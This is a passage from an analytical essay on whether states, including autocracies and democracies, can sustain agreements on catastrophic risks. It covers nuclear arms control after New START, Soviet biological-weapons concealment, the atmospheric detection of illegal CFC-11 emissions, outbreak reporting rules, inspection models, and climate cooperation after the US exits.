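Smallpox eradication is the most secure result because it doesn't depend on anyone's continued consent. Two official laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold the virus, but a government wouldn't bring the disease back by leaving the WHO. The hotline still exists in a modernized form, and the test ban remains in force. France and China refused to sign the ban and kept testing in the atmosphere, but no country has conducted an atmospheric test since China's in October 1980.

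The INF Treaty lasted 31 years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile of a banned range, which Russia denied. Short-notice inspections had ended in 2001, so the two countries had no agreed way to settle the dispute by visiting a site. Donald Trump's first administration also objected that the treaty left China free to build such missiles, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. The missiles eliminated under the treaty had been gone for almost three decades by then, but either country could now build new ones.

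New START was the last treaty limiting the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, those of the United States and Russia. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia also stopped the data exchanges, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), so the limits remained without most of the means of checking compliance.

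### Nuclear limits since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump did not take up the offer. This doesn't fit well with the idea that autocracies are the obstacle to cooperation. However, Russia's compliance would have been hard to check, because satellites can count silos and bombers but can't see how many warheads are inside a missile.

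Trump called New START a "bad deal" and asked for a modernized treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. Fox News puts the American and Russian stockpiles at roughly 4,000 warheads each. China has more than 600 and could have about 1,000 by 2030. China refuses to join talks while its arsenal is so much smaller, and Russia says any wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

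Adding those three countries would make five parties. In the stag hunt described earlier, a player who needs four partners has to be about 84% sure of each, compared with 50% for a single partner. Real arms control is less strict, since the United States would not abandon a treaty over one extra French warhead, but the calculation shows how insisting on a more complete treaty can result in no treaty.

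There were some early signs of progress. The day after the expiry, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov announced that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had agreed that talks should start soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). But he rejected the idea of informally observing the old limits. The two countries also restored a high-level military link they had suspended in 2021.

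The talks did not follow. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said there was no dialogue and Russia saw no point in making new proposals. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) reports that Peskov complained at the end of September that negotiations should have started "yesterday".

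On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated the sentence that Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on in Geneva. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their declaration set no reduction targets or timetable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump, Xi and Putin end summit without Ukraine or Iran deal*. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

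The sentence is a poor predictor of what governments will do. A treaty followed it within about two years, in 1987. The leaders of Russia, the United States, China, Britain and France repeated it in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the meeting could be a starting point for talks but saw no reason to expect them soon, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). He also wanted any agreement to cover new military technologies as well as nuclear weapons. His minister, Sergei Lavrov, went further at the Doha Forum, where he doubted that reviving the old agreements would be useful at all, as Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* reports. He said Russia first had to reassess the situation,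 including France's plans for nuclear deterrence in Europe.

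## What happens when an authoritarian government cheats or conceals?

When Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, the Soviet Union was also running the largest biological weapons programme in history, in breach of a treaty that had been in force for twelve years. It let American inspectors watch it destroy missiles but hid its work on anthrax and plague from them. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that autocracies can't be trusted with agreements on catastrophic risks. Concealment in China involving an ozone-destroying gas and outbreaks of new diseases came to light much faster. Both countries were one-party states, so something other than regime type must explain the difference.

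### Biological weapons without inspectors

The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile them. Nobody could check whether members complied. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet leadership expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, an organization that officially made vaccines and medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague and other diseases there and in military laboratories. According to Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, the programme was also turning smallpox into a weapon, even though the Soviet Union had proposed eradicating the disease.

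In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. The US government suspected an accident at a weapons plant and asked for an explanation in March 1980, but it had no access to the site or the patients. Some respected Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible. American and Russian researchers could not work out where the victims had been until the early 1990s. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, the direction the wind had blown on 2 April. Farm animals had died further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

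Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and provided the first proof from inside the programme. The British and American governments pressed Gorbachev in private and did not publish what they had learned, partly because they wanted his cooperation on Germany and on other arms treaties. Their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, where their hosts denied the programme. Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Alibek moved to the United States later that year and described it in detail. Russia agreed to let American and British teams visit its laboratories, but it never opened the military ones, and the visits ended in the mid-1990s. The United States still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

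The first senior defector left 14 years after the convention came into force. According to the earlier calculation with delayed detection, even a state with a discount factor of 0.95 would gain by cheating if detection took that long. No government imposed a serious penalty on Moscow afterwards.

The comparison with the West partly supports the pessimists. Britain and the United States made the same unchecked promise, and nobody has found that either ran anything comparable after 1975. So regime type may matter a good deal when a treaty depends entirely on good faith. But the Soviet government destroyed its medium-range missiles on schedule when inspectors were there to count them, which suggests it cheated where it could expect not to be caught.

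### Fifty years without verification

A democracy, the United States, blocked the main attempt to make the convention verifiable. Members tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the negotiations stopped in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Soviet generals had used the same argument about missiles.

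In 2022 the members put verification back on the agenda and created a working group to strengthen the convention. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, delegates in August 2026 had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of a draft report, but every paragraph lapses if they can't agree on the whole. The group works by consensus, so one government can stop it. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned wording about whether verification arrangements could be "legally-binding".

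The group scheduled its last session for 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a conference of all members in 2027. If the group fails, CBW Events expects many governments won't want to spend another four years on the subject. Even success would be modest, since the draft's proposal on verification is to set up another group to discuss possible arrangements, not to start inspections. The next conference after 2027 isn't due until 2032. The chairman warned delegates that researchers had already used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

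CBW Events also points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. That may be right, but it is difficult to test, since many governments may have avoided these weapons simply because they are hard to control.

### How air samples exposed a banned gas

Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to end the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2010. Manufacturers had used one of them, CFC-11, mainly to make insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production of it since 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to continue for decades but shrink as less gas remained in the foam.

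Scientists can check this without entering any country. CFC-11 lasts an average of about 57.5 years in the atmosphere, so if all emissions stopped, its concentration would fall by roughly 1.7% a year. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by 0.85% a year, which means emissions were replacing about half of what the atmosphere destroyed. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 it fell by only 0.4% a year, so emissions were replacing about three-quarters. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported this slowdown in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, using measurements from remote stations. With their simplest model, they estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes (give or take 5,000), or about a quarter, since 2012.

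The same measurements showed roughly where the new emissions came from. CFC-11 takes time to spread across the equator, and the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50%, so the new source was in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, two other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009. CFC-11 began to peak at the same times only after 2012. The researchers used weather records to trace the polluted air back to eastern Asia.

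Montzka and colleagues also looked for innocent explanations. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for up to half of the apparent increase in CFC-11 emissions, but in their simulations these changes did not reproduce the widening gap in CFC-11 concentrations between the hemispheres. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11 from foam, but a rise from demolition should have started in the rich countries that used most of the gas in the 1970s, and American emissions had fallen. They concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

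A station in Hawaii is too far away to identify a province. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used data from two much closer stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. As Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains, the team simulated how the weather carries plumes of pollution and compared the results with the measured concentrations. The pattern pointed mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012.

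That is at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The rest could have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries, but most of the world's industry has too few stations nearby to trace a source this way.

### China's response

Once scientists had pointed to eastern Asia, campaigners could investigate on the ground. Researchers for the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Blowing it* (2018) posed as buyers, and 18 factories in ten Chinese provinces admitted using banned CFCs. Traders told the researchers that most foam makers did the same because CFC-11 was cheaper and worked better.

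The government's reaction was inconsistent. In August 2018 it announced inspections of the whole foam industry (Reuters, 2018). But *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used* (Hou, 2019), an article in the state-run China Daily, quotes an official centre denying any large-scale use. Inspectors had checked 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in the raw materials of ten. They had also destroyed two illegal production sites and seized 29.9 tonnes of the gas, less than 0.5% of eastern China's extra annual emissions. The centre disclosed 14 earlier cases involving CFC-11 since 2010, so officials had known about some illegal production before foreign scientists reported it.

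Atmospheric measurements again provided a check on what officials said. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level, according to NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs many of the remote stations. The fall there accounted for about 60% (±30 percentage points) of the worldwide decline. The world has probably avoided a substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, calls the episode the first known substantive violation of the Montreal Protocol, and quotes Montzka as saying that the treaty seems to have passed a major test.

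Exposure may not be the only reason production fell. Evidence from related chemicals suggests that production in eastern China was already declining during 2017 and 2018, and the first study appeared only in May 2018. There is also no evidence that Beijing ordered the production. It seems to have failed to control private firms, and a government gives up much less by closing illegal foam suppliers than by dismantling a secret weapons programme.

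### Two outbreaks and the rules on reporting them

The disease later named SARS appeared in Guangdong, in southern China, in November 2002. Provincial officials investigated it and kept their findings secret. In February 2003 the WHO heard rumours of a deadly outbreak and asked about them. China then reported 305 cases and five deaths. Later that month an infected doctor from Guangzhou stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, where other guests caught the disease and carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

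Officials continued to conceal SARS cases in Beijing. In early April the health minister said the city had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, told journalists that a single military hospital had about 60. On 20 April the government raised the city's total from 37 to 339 and dismissed the minister and the mayor. SARS killed almost 800 people worldwide.

China had not broken the international rules on reporting, because the International Health Regulations then in force required governments to notify the WHO only of cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments agreed on new regulations in 2005. Since these took effect in 2007, a state has had to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency, whatever the disease, and to keep supplying accurate information. The WHO may also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm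 them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

Those duties applied when Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan. Local health officials' internal notices leaked on 30 December 2019, and the city published a statement the next day. The WHO asked for information on 1 January and got a reply on 3 January, a day late. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by about 3 January, but no sequence was public until 11 January, when a Shanghai scientist released one without official permission. For much of the first half of January, Wuhan reported no new cases, although its hospitals were admitting patients. Police reprimanded doctors who had warned colleagues. The government confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people and closed off Wuhan three days later. The city's mayor said about five million residents had already left. China maintains that it reported promptly.

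The first official report of Covid-19 therefore came within weeks of the earliest known cases, compared with about three months for SARS. The new rules may have helped, though the internet and China's own experience of SARS probably did too. But the improvement wasn't enough, because people could spread Covid-19 before they felt ill, and three weeks of misleading information did more harm than months had in 2003. Other governments also wasted time. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, but many countries, including rich democracies, did little during February.

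WHO members amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. They create a higher alert level, "pandemic emergency", require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules, and set up a committee to promote compliance. The United States rejected them. The amendments don't let the WHO send investigators without the government's consent or punish a government that hides an outbreak, so other countries would still learn of another concealment like those of 2003 and 2020 mainly through leaks.

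### Why states that want a deal refuse inspectors

Inspections can expose secret cheating, but governments seldom agree to them, even though an arms race is expensive for both sides. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspections can also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit. A visit that shows a base contains no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. Sometimes no arrangement can reveal enough to expose cheating without also revealing such weaknesses.

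They set this out in a model in which one state might arm secretly and another watches it. Complying pays for the first state if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c.

δ is the discount factor, λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit of avoiding an arms race, which the watching state can offer as a reward. G is what the weapon would be worth compared with being caught and punished, and c is the cost of trying. The right side is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, either because the weapon works and everyone learns of it or because the watching state finds the programme first.

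Suppose δ is 0.95, λ is 0.2, S is 3, c is 0.3 and the weapon's value, G, is 12. The deal then holds only if τ is at least 0.62. If G were 14, τ would have to be at least 0.79. When satellites and spies can reach the required τ by themselves, states can sign a treaty without inspections. Otherwise, the state has to let inspectors in, and a second condition applies. The total the two states have to share in peace must be at least as large as what the watching state could gain by exploiting the inspectors' knowledge plus what the inspected state could gain by expelling them and arming.

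That condition limits how high τ can be. If the inspected state is safe up to 0.8, any level of inspection between 0.62 and 0.8 will work. If it is safe only up to 0.5, there is no deal, although both sides would be better off with one. The model also implies that if inspections revealed only cheating, states could always reach a deal by inspecting more, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Iraq shows how obstructing inspectors can contribute to a war. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at an office that handled both hiding weapons and his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials read his obstruction as proof that he still had weapons, and the United States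 invaded in 2003. They had reason to be suspicious. Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years after the Gulf War of 1991, and the programme came to light only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

Democracies also have reasons to resist inspections. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have shown how few supplies it had. France might then have stopped believing British promises to defend it. The great powers did limit large warships, which took years to build and which foreign spies could count in the dockyards.

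The INF negotiators limited what inspections would reveal. They dropped the American demand for access to any site at any time. At the Soviet missile factory, the Americans used a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was a banned type without recording the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals' secrecy was hiding waste and incompetence more than military strength.

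Coe and Vaynman chose cases that cover almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the obstacle is at least common. But they had to infer motives from documents, and few records of internal Soviet discussions are available. In their theory, regime type matters because it affects how much an inspection reveals. If a free press already reports on a country's army and economy, an inspector will learn little new. A closed government has more to lose from the same visit, which could reveal corruption or dissent among its officers. It may therefore refuse inspection even if it doesn't intend to cheat, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it does.

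### When monitoring can replace trust

| Case | Duty at the time | How it came out | Time taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Complete ban, no inspection | A defector, then a new president | 14 years from the treaty's entry into force | Admission, but military laboratories stayed closed |
| CFC-11 | Ban on production, governments report their own figures | Air samples taken abroad | About 5 years | Inspections, and emissions back down by 2019 |
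| SARS | None for a new disease | Rumours, then an army surgeon | 3 months to the first report, 5 to an honest count in Beijing | Dismissals and stricter global rules |
| Covid-19 | Notification within 24 hours | Leaked notices and doctors | Weeks to the first report, 3 more to admit its spread between people | A lockdown that came too late |

Outsiders didn't have to rely on trust to detect the CFC-11 emissions because the gas crossed the border and couldn't be mistaken for legal emissions. The anthrax released at Sverdlovsk also formed a plume, which researchers eventually traced using similar reasoning about the wind. But that plume ended inside the Soviet Union, so they had to wait 13 years for permission to investigate there.

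Most work on biological weapons leaves no plume. It needs little space and uses much the same equipment as a vaccine plant. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, biology is one of the hardest subjects to verify because inspectors would have to visit many sites and look closely at each. The American rejection of a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 and Russia's closed military laboratories both fit that prediction.

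The evidence also has to arrive before the damage is done. Ozone loss builds up over decades, so noticing a violation after five years could still be soon enough, but with a fast-spreading virus even three weeks is too long. Health authorities elsewhere can test arriving travellers or aircraft wastewater for a new virus without the help of the country of origin. However, they have to know what to look for, and by then the virus is already spreading between countries.

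Detecting cheating does little if nobody acts on it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state caught cheating loses the benefits of the deal, but the British and American governments had good evidence of the Soviet programme by 1990 and chose to protect their other agreements with Gorbachev. China faced no heavy penalty over CFC-11 either. It eventually complied, perhaps because substitutes were available and it had little reason to defend the offending firms. Monitoring is a weaker substitute for trust when the cheating state values what it is hiding and its partners need its help on other issues.

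A neutral inspector could ease the conflict between transparency and security by reporting only whether a state complies. But both sides would have to trust the inspector to be competent and to keep their other secrets, and Iraq had good reason not to.

Democratic governments need checking too. In 2000, scientists at a state nuclear institute in South Korea, by then a democracy, secretly enriched a small amount of uranium, some of it to 77%, close to the level used in weapons. South Korea's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency required it to declare such work, but it did not do so until August 2004, a few months after accepting stricter inspections. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. The agency's board called the failure to report a matter of serious concern, but noted that the quantities were small and did not refer South Korea to the Security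 Council.

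## Can the others go on when a major state leaves?

Monitoring can expose a government that secretly breaks an agreement, but it does little about one that leaves openly. Since January 2025 the United States, a democracy under a populist president, has left the Paris Agreement on climate change and the WHO. It is the world's second-largest emitter of greenhouse gases and used to be the WHO's largest donor, so its exits are a good test of how well other countries can keep cooperating without a major power.

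### Leaving the climate treaties

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for emissions. Donald Trump took the United States out in his first term, Joe Biden brought it back in, and Trump began a second exit on his first day back in office. It took effect a year later, on 27 January 2026. Nearly every other country stayed in, including Argentina under Javier Milei, who is ideologically close to Trump (The Brussels Times, *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter*, 2026).

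On 7 January 2026 Trump also signed a memorandum on leaving 66 international bodies, 31 of them linked to the United Nations. The Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called the bodies wasteful, badly run or a threat to American sovereignty, according to Associated Press' *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of those on the list, so in that respect the retreat was smaller than it looked. But the list also included the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. The exit from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027 and will make the United States the only UN-recognized country outside it, according to the Spanish news site OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero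 de 2027*.

This second exit may be harder to reverse. The Senate approved the convention unanimously in 1992, and Barack Obama and Biden relied on that vote to join the Paris Agreement without asking the Senate again. A future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether that would take a new two-thirds vote. Other governments also have less reason to trust an American return. Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who admitted that her party had told partners the first Trump term was an aberration.

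The exits left other countries with less money and data. The United States stopped paying for the convention's work, left the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries, and cancelled other climate aid. The Biden administration had put American climate finance at about $11 billion in 2024. That is under 4% of the $300 billion a year that richer countries have promised to reach by 2035, but few governments gave as much. The Environmental Protection Agency also withheld American emissions data from the United Nations for the first time and moved to end its own reporting programme, according to Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026).

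So far outsiders have worked around the missing data. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) still estimated that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025. A national total is fairly easy to estimate from energy statistics, but detailed figures for individual factories and power stations would be much harder to replace.

### What it costs to make up the difference

If one country stops cutting emissions, the others can in principle cut more. In his climate model DICE, described in *A Question of Balance* (2008), the economist William Nordhaus assumed that the cost of cutting emissions rises much faster than the size of the cut, because countries use up the cheapest options first. If a country cuts a fraction m of its emissions, its cost is proportional to m^2.8.

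Suppose the world wants to cut its emissions by a fraction μ, but the countries taking part produce only a share s of them. Those countries then have to cut their own emissions by μ/s, and their total cost is proportional to

s × (μ/s)^2.8 = μ^2.8 × s^(−1.8).

If only some countries take part, the same global cut in emissions costs s^(−1.8) times as much as it would if all did, where s is the participants' share of global emissions. The United States produces about 13% of the world's carbon dioxide, so without it s is about 0.87 and the cut costs about 1.3 times as much. China produces about 32%, so without it s is about 0.68 and the cut costs about twice as much.

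| Who takes part | Share covered | Cut each member makes for a 40% global cut | Total cost | Cost to each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| All but the United States | 87% | 46% | 1.28 | 1.5 |
| All but the United States and China | 55% | 73% | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Half of world emissions | 50% | 80% | 3.5 | 7.0 |

If the United States leaves, the total cost rises by about 28%, and each remaining member's bill rises by nearly half because the members also have to cover the American share. That is expensive, but cooperation could still continue. If China left too, the bill for each of the others would be more than five times as high, and few governments could persuade their voters or their generals to pay it.

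The figures depend on the exponent. Nordhaus has used 2.6 in versions of the model since 2016, which lowers the extra cost to about 25% without the United States and about 200% with half of emissions covered. The formula also assumes that outsiders act as they would have anyway. If members burn less oil and coal, fuel gets cheaper and outsiders may burn more, so the cost could be higher. On the other hand, cheap solar panels cut emissions in Texas regardless of the president's position on the Paris Agreement.

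A more serious problem is that no country has to make up for the cuts a departing state fails to make. According to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026), UNEP's latest report finds that keeping the overshoot of the 1.5°C goal as small as possible would require cutting global emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, while countries' pledges add up to a cut of only 11% to 15%. If the United States did nothing, the others would have to cut their emissions by about half. They would be far short of what is needed even if it had stayed, and so far they have not made extra cuts to offset the warming caused by its exit. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimates that warming at about 0.1°C this century.

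### What the other emitters did

Countries had gone ahead without the United States before. It abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, and by July the others had reached a breakthrough in Bonn, according to *UN Climate Talks*, a timeline from the American think tank CFR. But a large country's exit gives the next most reluctant country more power. Kyoto could enter into force only if the richer countries that ratified it accounted for at least 55% of all richer countries' 1990 emissions. The United States accounted for 36% and Russia for 17%, so once the United States had left, Russia could block the treaty alone. Russia, Japan and Canada used this kind of leverage to win more generous credit for their forests.

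The figures for 2025 show no rush to follow the United States. Its emissions increased by far more than any other country's. All the other large economies cut their emissions or slowed their growth, according to Associated Press' *US is a big reason for the world losing ground in fight* (2026). The American increase was about 0.2% of the world total, which Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026) puts at 58.4 billion tonnes, slightly less than in 2024. (The small fall came partly from fewer wildfires, and emissions from fossil fuels still rose a little.)

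China, an autocracy, had less effect on the trend than its size might suggest. Its emissions grew by 0.5% in 2024, and UNEP expected them to peak around 2025, five years earlier than it had previously forecast, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. India's emissions grew by 3.6% and Indonesia's by 4.6%, while the European Union's fell by 2.1%.

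Loyalty to the Paris Agreement is probably not the main reason for these trends. NPR's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (2026) notes that the EU invested in wind, solar power and efficient appliances partly because Russia had invaded Ukraine. China makes most of the world's solar panels and profits when other countries buy them. A coalition is sturdier when its members would do much of the work anyway, but by the standard of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, the agreement then deserves less credit.

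Government policy is more worrying than emissions. The Egyptian news site El Balad, relaying a New York Times report, lists several retreats among the countries that stayed. The EU relaxed its phase-out of petrol cars and weakened some of its methane rules. Canada dropped its consumer carbon charge and its planned cap on oil and gas emissions, New Zealand lowered its methane target, and Brazil expanded offshore drilling. Britain and Japan kept to their plans. All of these countries are democracies, and most of their leaders are not populists.

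### Does one exit lead to others?

It is hard to tell how much the United States contributed to these retreats, because governments were also worried about energy prices, industry and elections. *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement* (2020), by Håkon Sælen, Jon Hovi, Detlef Sprinz and Arild Underdal, simulates the effects of a withdrawal. In its agent-based model, each country makes pledges, carries them out to some degree and then adjusts to what the others have promised and done.

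They found that the effect of an American exit depends most on how strongly countries reciprocate. If governments set their targets mainly by their own interests, the exit mainly raises American emissions. If they match one another, a disappointing round leads to lower targets in the next, and the exit eventually adds more to other countries' emissions than to American ones. Keeping warming below 2°C was already possible only under a narrow set of conditions, and even a temporary exit narrowed it much further. To stay below that limit, the other countries would have to raise their targets at the first opportunity and then keep almost all of their promises.

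We can't learn from a model like this how strongly real governments reciprocate. The seemingly reassuring emissions figures for 2025 mostly reflect power stations and cars bought years ago, so if governments are relaxing their policies because the United States did, the effect will show up in emissions only later. The next round of targets will be a better test of this than the last one.

Diplomats and campaigners disagree about whether the talks suffer. In the Associated Press' *Democrats from all levels attend UN climate talks*, Ilana Seid, Palau's ambassador to the United Nations, said no big country was really trying to influence decisions any more, and an activist called other countries' backtracking a "ripple effect". But Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, thought the talks were better off without the current Trump administration, the Chinese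 financial site CFi reports. During Trump's first term, his officials attended the talks and promoted coal.

### Two summits without Washington

The United States sent no delegation to COP30, the climate convention's annual conference, held in Brazil in November 2025. It was the country's first absence since the convention was adopted, according to C2ES, an American climate think tank. The other countries still reached an agreement, which included a promise to triple the money for adapting to climate change by 2035. E&E News' *Deal or 'meh' deal?* judged the deal stronger than the hosts' proposal from the final days, though Europe and other rich countries had resisted paying the money sooner. Deborah Martinez, who studies populism at Radboud University, blamed populist leaders for the deal's weakness and noted that it contained no new commitment on fossil fuels. She added that India had delayed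 its pledge and that Russia's would allow its emissions to rise.

COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, went worse. It overran, becoming the longest COP in history, and the parties failed to agree on the main political statement, the "Antalya pact". They did adopt 46 narrower decisions, including new arrangements for the fund that pays for adaptation, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*.

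The pact failed because of a dispute among the countries present. A small group blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and a larger one refused to accept a text without it, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the final objections came from the EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out, and says that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. Chatterjee and Kung write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, but the two accounts mostly agree on who refused what.

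So the last governments to say no were mainly democracies that wanted a stronger text. Whether they were right depends on what the weaker pact would have been worth. It would have reaffirmed the need to limit warming and endorsed a plan for adaptation money, but its language on carbon capture might have helped governments justify producing more fossil fuel. According to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), the parties also failed to agree on how to measure progress towards tripling adaptation money. The promise made in Brazil therefore still has no agreed starting point.

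An American delegation might have brokered a compromise at COP31, or it might have joined the group blocking the words "fossil fuels". COP30 reached a deal without the United States and COP31 did not, so the American absence can't be the whole explanation. The consensus rule matters at least as much, because it lets a few governments block an agreement among nearly two hundred. Many countries have responded by working in smaller groups. In Antalya, about 80 signed up to a goal of getting 35% of the world's final energy use from electricity by 2035. No country could veto the goal, but it isn't binding, and electricity from coal would count towards it.

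### Making outsiders pay

Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) proposes a way to hold a coalition together. Club members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, the tariff could make staying out cost more than joining, but it would apply even to products unrelated to carbon.

He simulated the choices of 15 countries and regions. Without a tariff, no coalition was stable if it made more than minimal emissions cuts. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of only a few percent was enough to bring in almost everyone. With a carbon price of $100, even a 10% tariff left participation low, because paying the tariff was cheaper than joining. The model suggests that trade penalties can support moderate cuts much more easily than deep ones.

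The simulation assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus recognized this problem and wanted to change trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, but a government that has just left a climate treaty is unlikely to agree to that. In October 2025 the United States threatened tariffs and other penalties against countries that supported a carbon charge on shipping, and members of the UN's shipping agency voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Saudi Arabia had proposed the delay, so American pressure was not the only cause. But the episode shows that a powerful outsider can also use the threat of tariffs to discourage countries from joining an agreement.

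A uniform tariff would also hurt some countries much more than others. American exports are worth about 11% of the country's GDP, so if American exporters absorbed all of a 3% tariff, they would lose at most about 0.3% of GDP. Vietnam's exports are worth more than 80% of its GDP, so it could lose up to about 2.4%. The penalty would put the most pressure on small trading economies and the least on the large country whose exit caused the problem. Many of those small economies are poor and have contributed little to warming, while the United States has produced nearly a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1850.

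The closest thing to a climate club is the EU's carbon border tax, which began charging in 2026. It applies only to a few carbon-intensive goods, such as steel, cement and fertilizer, and the charge depends on the emissions from making them. The tax is therefore easier to defend than Nordhaus's tariff but puts less pressure on governments. Some countries have reportedly responded by pricing carbon at home to keep the revenue, which is the effect Nordhaus hoped for. But Chatterjee and Kung list the tax among developing countries' grievances at COP31, and resentment of it made the talks harder.

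### The WHO without its largest donor

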